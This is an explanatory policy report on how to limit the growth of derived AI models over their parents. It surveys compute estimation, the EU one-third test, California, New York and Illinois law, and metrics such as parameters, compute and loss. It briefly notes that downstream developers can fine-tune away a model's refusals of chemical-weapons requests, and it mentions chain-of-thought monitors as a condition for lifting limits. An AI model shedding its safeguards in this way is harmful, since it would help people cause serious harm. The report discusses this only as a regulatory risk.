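# Limiting how far a fine-tuned or distilled AI model may exceed its parent

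## Parent models, derived models and what a limit on growth would be

A limit on derived models is a rule about how much more capable an AI model may be than its parent, the earlier model from which someone made it. A model is derived if its maker started from the parent's weights, the numbers that determine how a network behaves, or trained it substantially on the parent's outputs. Derivation can run through many generations, and the first model in the chain, trained from scratch, is the root model. A developer's next product, its successor model, may fall outside the chain, because the developer may have started afresh instead of continuing to train the previous model.

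As of December 2026, no law appears to limit how far a derived model may exceed its parent. The laws in force impose duties on models whose training exceeds a set amount, and the stricter proposals also mostly use absolute thresholds. A relative limit would need a definition of what grows and a way to measure that growth, and both depend on how developers make one model from another.

### How one model becomes another

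A language model is a network with millions or, more often now, billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers use "weights" to mean nearly the same thing. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns an input into an output.

In pretraining, a developer starts with random parameter values and trains the network on a large, varied body of text. The network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), and after every batch the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The result is a base model with broad knowledge that isn't specialized for any particular task. It has no parent unless another model generated a substantial part of the training text.

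Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that it uses the same basic operations as pretraining and differs only in the amount of training, the kind of data and the effect. The derived model inherits all the parent's weights, slightly altered, and normally has the same number of parameters. The paper compares three families of fine-tuned models with their base models, among them Minerva, which Google fine-tuned on mathematics. In every case the fine-tuning used less than a tenth of the computation of the original training. Fine-tuning can have a large effect on narrow tasks, but the usual view is that it changes general capability little. However, those three families date from 2022, and the technique itself sets no limit on how much computation fine-tuning can use.

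In fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program grades the attempts, and training makes the well-graded behaviour more likely. As in other fine-tuning, the derived model starts from the parent's weights. Its new skills come from the grading and the model's own attempts, so there may be no body of text in which an inspector could find them.

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The student inherits some of the teacher's answers, style and ways of working through a problem, but it need not receive any of the teacher's weights. It can therefore be smaller, have a different internal design, and belong to a company that has never held those weights.

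Model expansion adds parameters to a trained network, by adding layers or widening existing ones, and then continues training. The expanded network includes the parent's weights, so the developer does not have to repeat the parent's training. Among the techniques that directly reuse a parent's weights, it is the one intended to increase the parameter count.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually relatives that share a root, by averaging them or by adding up the changes each has undergone. The result has several parents and may combine all their skills, yet making it can take almost no training, which is a problem for any rule that counts only training. Quantisation poses the opposite problem because it changes every weight without adding any ability. It rounds each weight so that it takes up less memory, for example four bits where the parent used sixteen. The derived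 model is normally as good as its parent or slightly worse, but it runs on cheaper machines.

### Counting the training

The common yardstick for all this is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, counted in floating-point operations or FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled, as against the car's speed, which corresponds to a chip's operations per second. Developers seldom read the figure off a meter. They estimate it:

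training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts that backward pass at about twice the cost of the forward one. Two and four make six.

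Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, its training compute was 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure that *UberWeb* (2026) lists.

The formula omits attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the same passage. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, dropped that term because it usually came to less than 10% of the total in the models under study. This is safe as long as the network's width is far greater than a twelfth of the passage length. A network 4,096 numbers wide easily meets that condition with passages of 4,000 tokens but fails it with passages of 50,000, so the estimate is too low for training on very long documents.

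A second possible mistake is to use the wrong parameter count for N. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. *UberWeb* counts only the active ones, which with 17 trillion tokens gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10²⁵, about thirty times as much, and would wrongly place the model above a European legal threshold.

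Such thresholds are powers of ten. The European Union uses 10²⁵ FLOP, and California uses 10²⁶, which is one order of magnitude higher. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimated the best split of a given compute budget between parameters and tokens. By one of its methods, a model with 280 billion parameters and 7.1 trillion tokens takes just over 10²⁵ FLOP, and one with a trillion parameters and 26.5 trillion tokens takes 1.6 × 10²⁶. Another of its methods gives 5.7 × 10²⁶ for the trillion-parameter model, so these figures are rough guides. Developers also deliberately depart from the optimum. For a 10-billion-parameter model, the first of these methods recommends about 22 tokens per parameter, while Qwen3-8B had 4,500. A small model trained for very long is cheap to run afterwards, and its training compute can equal that of a far larger model.

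### Why compute predicts capability on average

More parameters let a network store more patterns, and more text gives it more patterns to find. Compute rises with both. Researchers have found that as parameters, data and compute increase together, a model's average error on unseen text falls along a smooth curve. These regularities are called scaling laws. Predicting text well takes some of the knowledge and skill that went into writing it, so lower error tends to bring better performance on real tasks, but this link is much looser than the one between compute and error. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that early models in the GPT-3 line scored close to zero on an arithmetic test and that performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, though that is often the kind of score that matters.

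The prediction also becomes less reliable over time. The same article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, a developer three years later needs a sixteenth of the compute for the same result, so a fixed threshold covers fewer and fewer of the models its drafters meant to cover. Comparing a parent with a model derived from it soon afterwards should reduce this problem. But the comparison is imperfect too, because an operation used for fine-tuning may not add the same capability as one used for pretraining.

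### Authorised scope, and how an assessment goes out of date

The authorised scope of a parent model is the set of capabilities and uses that someone has assessed and allowed. There is no general legal concept of that name. Anyone applying a growth limit would have to piece the scope together from documents written for other purposes.

The safety assessment is more useful than the licence terms or the conditions of release, because it records what the model could do when testers tried it. Licence terms are an agreement about what a recipient may do with the model. They usually address uses, so a derived model could become far more capable without breaching them. Conditions of release cover matters such as whether outsiders get the weights or only access through the developer's servers, and which customers may have that access.

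The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to post a machine-readable report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The report would list the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, such as enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing weights or adding a feature. Under this definition, an assessment holds for a model under given conditions and can lapse when those conditions change. However, the bill's examples concern what a developer does with its own model, and it is harder to deal with what others do with it.

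Suppose a developer tests a model the size of Qwen3-8B, finds that it gives no meaningful help with making toxic chemicals, and publishes the weights. Another firm then trains it on 10 billion more tokens of chemistry. This takes 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the formula, less than 0.03% of the compute used to train the parent. The growth ratio, which is the derived model's value on some measure divided by the parent's, is exactly 1 for parameters and about 1.0003 for compute. It might be 2 for scores on a chemistry test. The developer's assessment of the parent was accurate, but nobody has tested the derived model that the firm's customers are now using.

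The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern seen with Minerva in mathematics. The choice of measure matters so much because the same derived model has hardly grown or has doubled, depending on what the rule counts.

### Trigger, gate and ceiling

Limits vary in strictness. A trigger imposes duties once a model passes it. A developer may cross a gate only with permission, and nobody may cross a ceiling.

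Current AI laws in the EU and California impose duties on developers when a model's training compute passes a threshold, but neither law requires them to get permission before training a larger model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, track serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and other modifications. Large developers must write, publish and apply a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and they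 face penalties for violations, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*.

Gates exist mainly in proposals. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which considers it unlikely to pass Congress. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also wants legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a halt to development as infeasible and undesirable but asks for "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. One form would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build later ones; Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’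 on AI*. A waiting period restricts how soon one generation can follow another, but not how much more capable it can be. Amodei's outline addresses that separately by requiring companies to meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Governments can also stop a model without a gate. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to two of its models for nearly three weeks because of restrictions under US export controls, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* recounts. The restrictions came after the models were available, under law written for other purposes, and set no standard for judging the next model.

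The clearest proposed ceiling is in the same Sanders and Casar bill. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities matching or exceeding those of humans across a broad range of tasks. A parent model would therefore be unlawful if someone could easily turn it into such a system. An assessor would have to try modifying the model as well as testing it, and the result would depend heavily on how much work still counts as easy.

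All these lines are absolute, except perhaps the safety thresholds, whose form Amodei's outline leaves open. A limit on growth is relative, and it could take any of the three forms. A derived model whose growth ratio passed a set value might need a fresh assessment or a permit, or might be forbidden outright. The EU already has one relative trigger. Under its guidelines, a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's compute can make the modifier answerable as a provider. Absolute and relative lines apply to different models. Doubling the compute of a parent at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would still leave it below both the European and the Californian thresholds, while 2% more training would take a parent at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP past California's.

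## Deciding which modified models a rule covers

A rule that limits how far a derived model may exceed its parent must first state which modifications count and who is responsible for them. No legislature appears to have written such a definition for this kind of limit, but several have defined when a modified model becomes a new one for the purpose of other legal duties. Their definitions differ enough that the same fine-tuning can make a company responsible under EU law but not under California law, or the reverse.

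### The European one-third test

The EU's AI Act recognises that modifying a general-purpose model can produce a new one, but it does not specify when that happens. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result, and so owes the Act's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

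The criterion is a guide to the underlying test but does not replace it, so a modification that used little compute could still count as significant if it transformed the model's abilities. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

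The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model. A fixed threshold would cover light modifications of large models and miss heavy modifications of small ones. If the number of parameters stays the same, the test only compares the number of training tokens. Qwen3-8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, would reach the threshold after another 12 trillion.

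But the line also depends on how much text the parent was trained on, and the argument about size does not justify that. A model with the same 8 billion parameters but only 22 training tokens per parameter would reach the line after about 59 billion more tokens, about two hundred times sooner. One could defend the difference by arguing that a given amount of text adds less to a model already trained on a great deal, but the Commission does not make that argument.

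The effect is most striking with very large parents. If a parent was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an outside company can use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it and stay below the one-third line of 10²⁶. That is nine times the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company used the same amount to train a model from scratch, it would owe all the duties that come with that threshold. By starting from a much stronger model, it probably ends up with a more capable one, but it owes none of those duties unless the Commission finds the change significant on other grounds.

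There is also a gap for parent models just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a parent took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and an outside company adds 2 × 10²⁴. When assessing systemic risk, the Commission counts the compute behind any weights that a developer reuses, so the modified model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. But the outside company used less than a third of the parent's compute, so it is not the modified model's provider under the indicative criterion, and the original developer never trained a model of that size. Based on compute alone, neither company is clearly responsible, though the Commission could still decide that the change was significant.

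Many modifiers will not know the parent's training compute, because its developer has not disclosed it. If they cannot estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure:

- a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, if the parent is a model with systemic risk;
- a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²², if it is any other general-purpose model.

For the parent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a modifier who doesn't know that figure faces a threshold thirty times lower. Modifiers therefore have good reason to look for it, or even for a rough estimate, and a parent's developer can save its customers a good deal of trouble by publishing the figure.

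### What a modifier owes, and what happens below the line

When the parent is an ordinary general-purpose model, a modifier that becomes a provider has limited duties. It must document its own changes, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. If the parent carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties of assessing and reducing risk. The Commission's reason is that the original developer could not reasonably foresee what such a large modification would do.

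For now this affects very few companies. The European Commission says in its published answers that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the guidelines describe the criterion as primarily forward-looking. Most modified models will therefore fall below the threshold, where the rules are least clear. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must keep the model's documentation accurate after a smaller change, or whether a series of small changes counts as a large one. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even though it did not make the change and may not know about it. The Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider about their changes.

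Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to require licensees to report modifications, submit to audits and refrain from certain kinds of fine-tuning. This works for a commercial licence with a few known customers but fits badly with open release, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models depend on a licence that lets anyone modify the model freely. The Commission allows only proportionate restrictions aimed at uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights.

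Orrick also suggests that a company may become the provider by selling a modified model under its own name, however much compute it used for the modification. This is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which require a significant change to the model. If Orrick were right, a very large number of small businesses that rebrand a lightly tuned model would count as providers.

### The original developer's later training

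The one-third threshold applies only to outsiders. For the company that trained the parent, the Commission treats everything after the start of the large pretraining run as one model's life cycle, including later training by the company or on its behalf, whether before or after release. The Commission takes this broad view because developers move back and forth between techniques such as distillation, quantisation and merging, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

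A developer could therefore double the compute behind its own model and, under the Act, still have the same model. The Act would still regulate it. If the model carries systemic risk, the developer must assess and reduce that risk throughout the life cycle. Every provider must also keep its technical documentation up to date, unless an open-source exemption applies. But the Act sets no fixed amount of further training at which the developer must treat the result as a new model.

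When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's servers, it is less clear who modified it. The customer supplies the examples and pays for the training, but the developer holds the resulting weights. The Commission would decide case by case who made the modification, and it names control over the weights as an important factor. If it decides the developer did, the fine-tuned version is part of the developer's existing model. If the same customer instead downloads open weights and trains on the same examples, the one-third test applies.

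This arrangement suits a law that allocates duties, but a growth limit that copied it would exempt the companies best able to produce a large jump, since they have the most compute and the strongest parent models. It would be better to decide whether a model has changed enough to be covered, regardless of who changed it, and then decide separately who must comply.

### SB 1047 and its class of derivatives

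California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, remains the most developed American attempt to sort modified models. Its main category was the covered model, one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. According to the law firm Pillsbury, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. An earlier version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, had no cost condition for fine-tuning.

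Anything below that line was a "covered model derivative". Foley & Lardner (2024) list several kinds, including copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and copies with other changes made after training. Unmodified copies and, in Pillsbury's account, certain combinations also counted. The bill barred developers from making either a covered model or a derivative available for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm.

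SB 1047 would thus have classified every copy of a covered model as either a derivative of an existing covered model or a new one. The European guidelines are less complete. This coverage would have placed a heavier burden on the original developer, which would have had to consider what others might do with its model. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a major difference from SB 53, the law that California did enact, is that SB 1047 would have obliged developers to take steps against downstream misuse, while SB 53 does not make them liable for it.

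SB 1047 also set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 30% of the original compute for a parent at the 10²⁶ minimum, close to Europe's third. It is 10% for a parent of 3 × 10²⁶ and 1% for one ten times larger. The Californian threshold would therefore have shrunk as a share of the parent's compute as models grew, whereas the European allowance grows with the parent. The Californian approach is preferable if a given amount of extra training is more worrying in a stronger model, which is probably the case when the concern is dangerous capability.

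### Cumulative counting in California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws enacted so far add the compute used for later modifications to a model's total, rather than putting derivatives in a separate class. New York's RAISE Act now shares the definition of a frontier model in California's SB 53, which counts later modifications towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

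Adding the compute from each round of training works well when a company keeps training its own model. A developer that starts at 8 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning has a frontier model at 1.1 × 10²⁶, and no one has to settle whether the model is new. Adding the amounts is harder when one company trained the original model and another trained it further.

The engrossed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the bill with a chamber's amendments worked in) sets its frontier model threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any material modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It does not require the preceding model to be the developer's own, so on this wording a company that fine-tunes a parent of 3 × 10²⁶ operations has a frontier model after the first step of training.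 But the bill defines a frontier developer as a person who trains such a model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" of the definition. That phrase could mean that the person must supply more than 10²⁶ operations itself, in which case almost no modifier would qualify as a frontier developer.

Two sentences in an earlier amendment to Illinois Senate Bill 315 provided that the original developer was not responsible for a version made by an unaffiliated person, and that the unaffiliated person counted as a frontier developer if it met the definition with respect to that version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed in May, deletes both sentences, and the engrossed bill also lacks them. Without them, it is open to argument whether the original developer is responsible for such a version. It is also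 open to argument whose compute a modifier has to count, which the deleted sentences would not have settled.

Opponents of the bill feared the broad reading, and one argues in WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that smaller companies adapting frontier or open models would typically fall within the definition. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but about 30 are projected to by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Each of these possible parent models could have thousands of fine-tuned versions.

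The consequences for a small company would still be moderate. The bill requires written safety frameworks and independent audits only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When deploying a model, a smaller frontier developer would have to publish a short report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It would also have to notify the state of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

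The table shows how these rules apply to a company that modifies someone else's model. It uses the EU's indicative criterion as written and assumes that the fine-tuning in the second and third rows cost more than $10 million.

| Parent's compute (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | EU: modifier becomes provider | SB 1047: new covered model | State laws, parent's compute counted | State laws, only modifier's compute counted |
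|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²² | No | No, a derivative | Frontier model | Not covered |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | Frontier model | Not covered |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Frontier model | Frontier model |
| 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²³ | Yes | No | Not covered | Not covered |

The first row is by far the most common case, and its result under the state laws depends entirely on an unsettled question of interpretation. Only the European rule covers the last row, a model about the size of Qwen3-8B with a third more training, because the American texts are limited to models near the frontier.

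The state laws also let developers decide which changes to their own models count as substantial. A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model, and a large developer's safety framework must describe how it determines when a modification is substantial enough. Two companies could set very different standards and both comply. But for anyone drafting a growth limit, these frameworks may be useful evidence of when developers think an old assessment stops being valid.

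### Distilled models under the RAISE Act

A student model trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs may contain none of the teacher's weights, so a rule that counts only the compute behind reused weights would not cover it. In its first version of the RAISE Act, New York's legislature defined frontier models to include any model produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to an alert on JD Supra. The bill defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar capabilities as the larger one".

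Published commentaries disagree on whether the clause survives. An article in the National Law Review reports that the amended law still covers distilled models and still requires a compute cost above $100 million for other frontier models. But the article predates the amendments, which it describes as "to be enacted in January 2026", and both features match the original text. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Four days later, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reported that the amended law had removed both the cost threshold and the distillation clause. Gluck's comparison supports Cooley, finding that the New York and California model definitions differ only in New York's territorial and academic qualifiers. The better view is that distilled models no longer have special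 status in New York, and that a student is a frontier model only if its own training passes 10²⁶ operations.

The deleted clause would have been hard to apply. It required comparing two models' capabilities, and a developer could have disputed what "similar" meant or which tests to use. It also applied only to students smaller than their teachers, so a company that distilled a frontier model into a larger network might have avoided it. Even so, it was a rare provision under which descent from a powerful model was enough to cover a much cheaper one, and a growth limit that covers distillation will need something similar.

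### Federal bills

At least two bills in Congress touch on modified models. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial modification depends on a change in deployment and specifies no amount of further training. The superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar propose treats a model's possible derivatives as a reason to forbid the parent, rather than setting out when a derivative needs its own assessment. Neither bill sets a threshold for the ordinary case, in which an outside company fine-tunes a lawful model.

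Federal executive policy has not supplied one either. Crowell & Moring note that an executive order set up a voluntary regime for frontier models and left the director of the National Security Agency to set the compute threshold.

### The argument over downstream developers

These definitions reflect a disagreement about whether the law should cover modifiers at all. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls modifiers "downstream developers", a term that includes anyone who modifies another actor's model by fine-tuning it, building software around it that extends what it can do, or other means. The term covers more than the makers of derived models, because software around a model can add abilities without changing its weights.

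The case for regulating downstream developers begins with the weakness of rules that cover only the original developer. A developer may train its model to refuse requests for advice on chemical weapons, and a downstream developer may train the refusal away. A downstream developer can also cause harm unintentionally, since improving a model's chemistry for a legitimate purpose may make the model more useful to a poisoner. The original developer cannot foresee every such change, and the downstream developer knows what it did. Duties could be fairly specific, such as testing the modified model for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents.

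The objections are serious and mainly practical. Downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations, are spread around the world, and are growing in number. Regulation tends to burden the smallest developers most. Many also lack the information they would need to comply. A developer who did not train the parent may not have its safety test results, and without that baseline it is difficult to tell which risks the modification added.

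A regulator could instead require the original developer to build safeguards that survive modification or to restrict what customers may change. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but Williams and colleagues warn that it may encourage developers to be too restrictive and may leave the regulator unable to intervene directly when the safeguards fail. They also consider passing no new legislation, and instead issuing voluntary guidance and clarifying how tort law, the law of compensation for harm, applies to modifiers. That would keep the regime narrow but might do too little.

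They recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and some duties on original developers to reduce the risk from modifications. They recommend no duties for downstream developers yet, only that policymakers monitor these developers and be prepared to introduce targeted obligations where they can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This seems right as far as it goes, but the hard part is deciding which developers to target. Compute is a convenient way to select a few modifiers from many, but it selects those who did a lot of training, and removing a model's refusals or sharpening one dangerous skill can take very little. A rule based on risk would probably also need to cover some modifications far below any compute threshold, using the subject of the fine-tuning data or the results of a capability test.

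### Regulating companies instead of models

Another response to these difficulties is to regulate large developers as companies instead of deciding which models count. The state laws already do this in part. New York at first defined a large developer as one that spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in total. The amended law instead uses annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the change narrows the group with the heavier duties. The law still covers only companies that have trained a frontier model.

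A fuller version would drop the model test and require a company above a certain size to manage the risks of everything it builds. Nobody would have to decide whether a new release was a modification or a new model, and the company could not escape its duties by distilling a large model into several small ones. The thousands of small businesses that fine-tune models for their own customers would fall outside the rule. The rule would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Illinois takes a step in this direction by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the state in writing.

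Revenue is a poor guide to danger, however. A well-funded start-up can train a frontier model before it has sold much. Because the state laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, a company whose sales rise sharply in February does not count as large until the following January. The threshold may also come to include companies that legislators did not have in mind. The opponent quoted by WTTW News expected $500 million to become unremarkable as the industry grows.

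A small company that fine-tunes a powerful open model is harder to cover with company-based duties than with any compute threshold, because no plausible company-size threshold would include it. Company-based duties work best for a large developer that repeatedly trains its own models, which is where the European test is weakest. A growth limit could use company size to decide who must keep detailed records and pay for independent tests. It would still have to define derivation model by model, because a parent and the model derived from it often belong to different companies.

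## Choosing what to limit: parameters, compute, loss or test scores

A growth limit has to compare the parent and the derived model on some quantity. The realistic candidates are parameter count, training compute, pretraining loss and scores on tests of ability. Parameters and compute are inputs, so a developer knows them, at least roughly, before training begins. Loss and test scores, which are results of training, are closer to what the limit is meant to control, but they are harder to compare and sometimes easier to distort.

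### Parameters

A parameter cap might allow a derived model at most 1.5 times as many parameters as its parent. An inspector with both sets of weights can count the parameters in minutes, with little room for dispute. But the cap would catch little besides model expansion. Fine-tuning and merging normally leave the count unchanged, and a distilled student is usually smaller than its teacher, so all of these would pass with a growth ratio of 1 or less.

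To be hard to avoid, a parameter cap would also have to cover both total and active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parallel blocks, called experts. The total count limits how much the network can store, while the active count determines how much computation each token receives. If the cap covered only active parameters, a developer could double the number of experts, send each token through as many as before and report no growth. A cap on the total alone would still let the developer send each token through more of the existing experts.

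Even then, a network of fixed size can improve a lot. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, built GLM-5.4 on a 750-billion-parameter model and says that it matches models of 2 to 3 trillion. If so, better training had the same effect as roughly three to four times as many parameters. That multiple is rough, because the comparison is the company's own and models of 2 trillion parameters differ a great deal among themselves. Still, a developer can clearly improve a model without enlarging it, by training on more text, choosing better text or adding reinforcement learning. It can also run each token through the same layers several times, which adds computation but no parameters.

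Small models are cheaper to run, so developers already have a commercial reason to do most of what a parameter cap would require. A cap would push them further in the same direction. It seems worth having only as an easy check for unreported increases in a model's size.

### Compute

A limit on compute covers more than a limit on parameters, because every kind of further training uses compute. A developer can also estimate compute in advance, so a compute limit can stop a large jump before the model exists, which a limit on loss or test scores can't do.

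But compute now explains less of the difference between models than it used to. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), many took far less, and outsiders had generally guessed too high. On these figures, several of the world's strongest models would not meet California's and New York's definition of a frontier model.

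Kaplan goes further and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶, even if it didn't restrict the speed of its own research. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Much of that compute does not appear in the total for a single training run.

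Algorithmic efficiency is the main reason for the change, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure it. They put many models on one scale of capability, C, using their results on many tests, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. k can be estimated separately from b within a family of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, the average estimate of k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), which is about six.

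That is much faster than the earlier figure of efficiency doubling every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. It is also very uncertain. The estimate is fourfold for one Llama family and twentyfold for another, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. At the central estimate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two.

More efficient training methods also weaken a relative limit, though less than they weaken a fixed threshold. Suppose a developer trains a six-month-old parent further, using a third of its original compute, which gives a growth ratio of 1.33. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, methods are now about 2.4 times as efficient as when the parent was trained, so the extra training is equivalent to about 0.8 of the parent's original run and the effective ratio is 1.8. This calculation is rough, because the sixfold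 figure comes from whole training runs and may not carry over to further training.

According to the same equation, a compute limit allows little improvement if only compute changes. Doubling F adds 0.168 × ln 2, or 0.12 units of capability. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so a doubling equals about two and a half months of progress. If a derived model improves on its parent by much more than this, the improvement probably comes from something that a count of operations does not measure, such as better data, a better method or the outputs of a stronger teacher.

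### Loss

To measure pretraining loss, a tester runs a base model on text it did not see in training and records the probability, p, that it gave to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time.

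In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on this number in an essay that OpenAI published with its loss figures. The figures come from OpenAI's internal code, which the company considers its best guide to progress in pretraining. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at losses below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be.

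The essay proposes that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would show this by reaching a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. That research result would lift the limits, and no regulator would need to be involved. These limits are absolute and cover the whole industry, whereas a growth limit would apply the same measure to the difference between a parent and its derived model.

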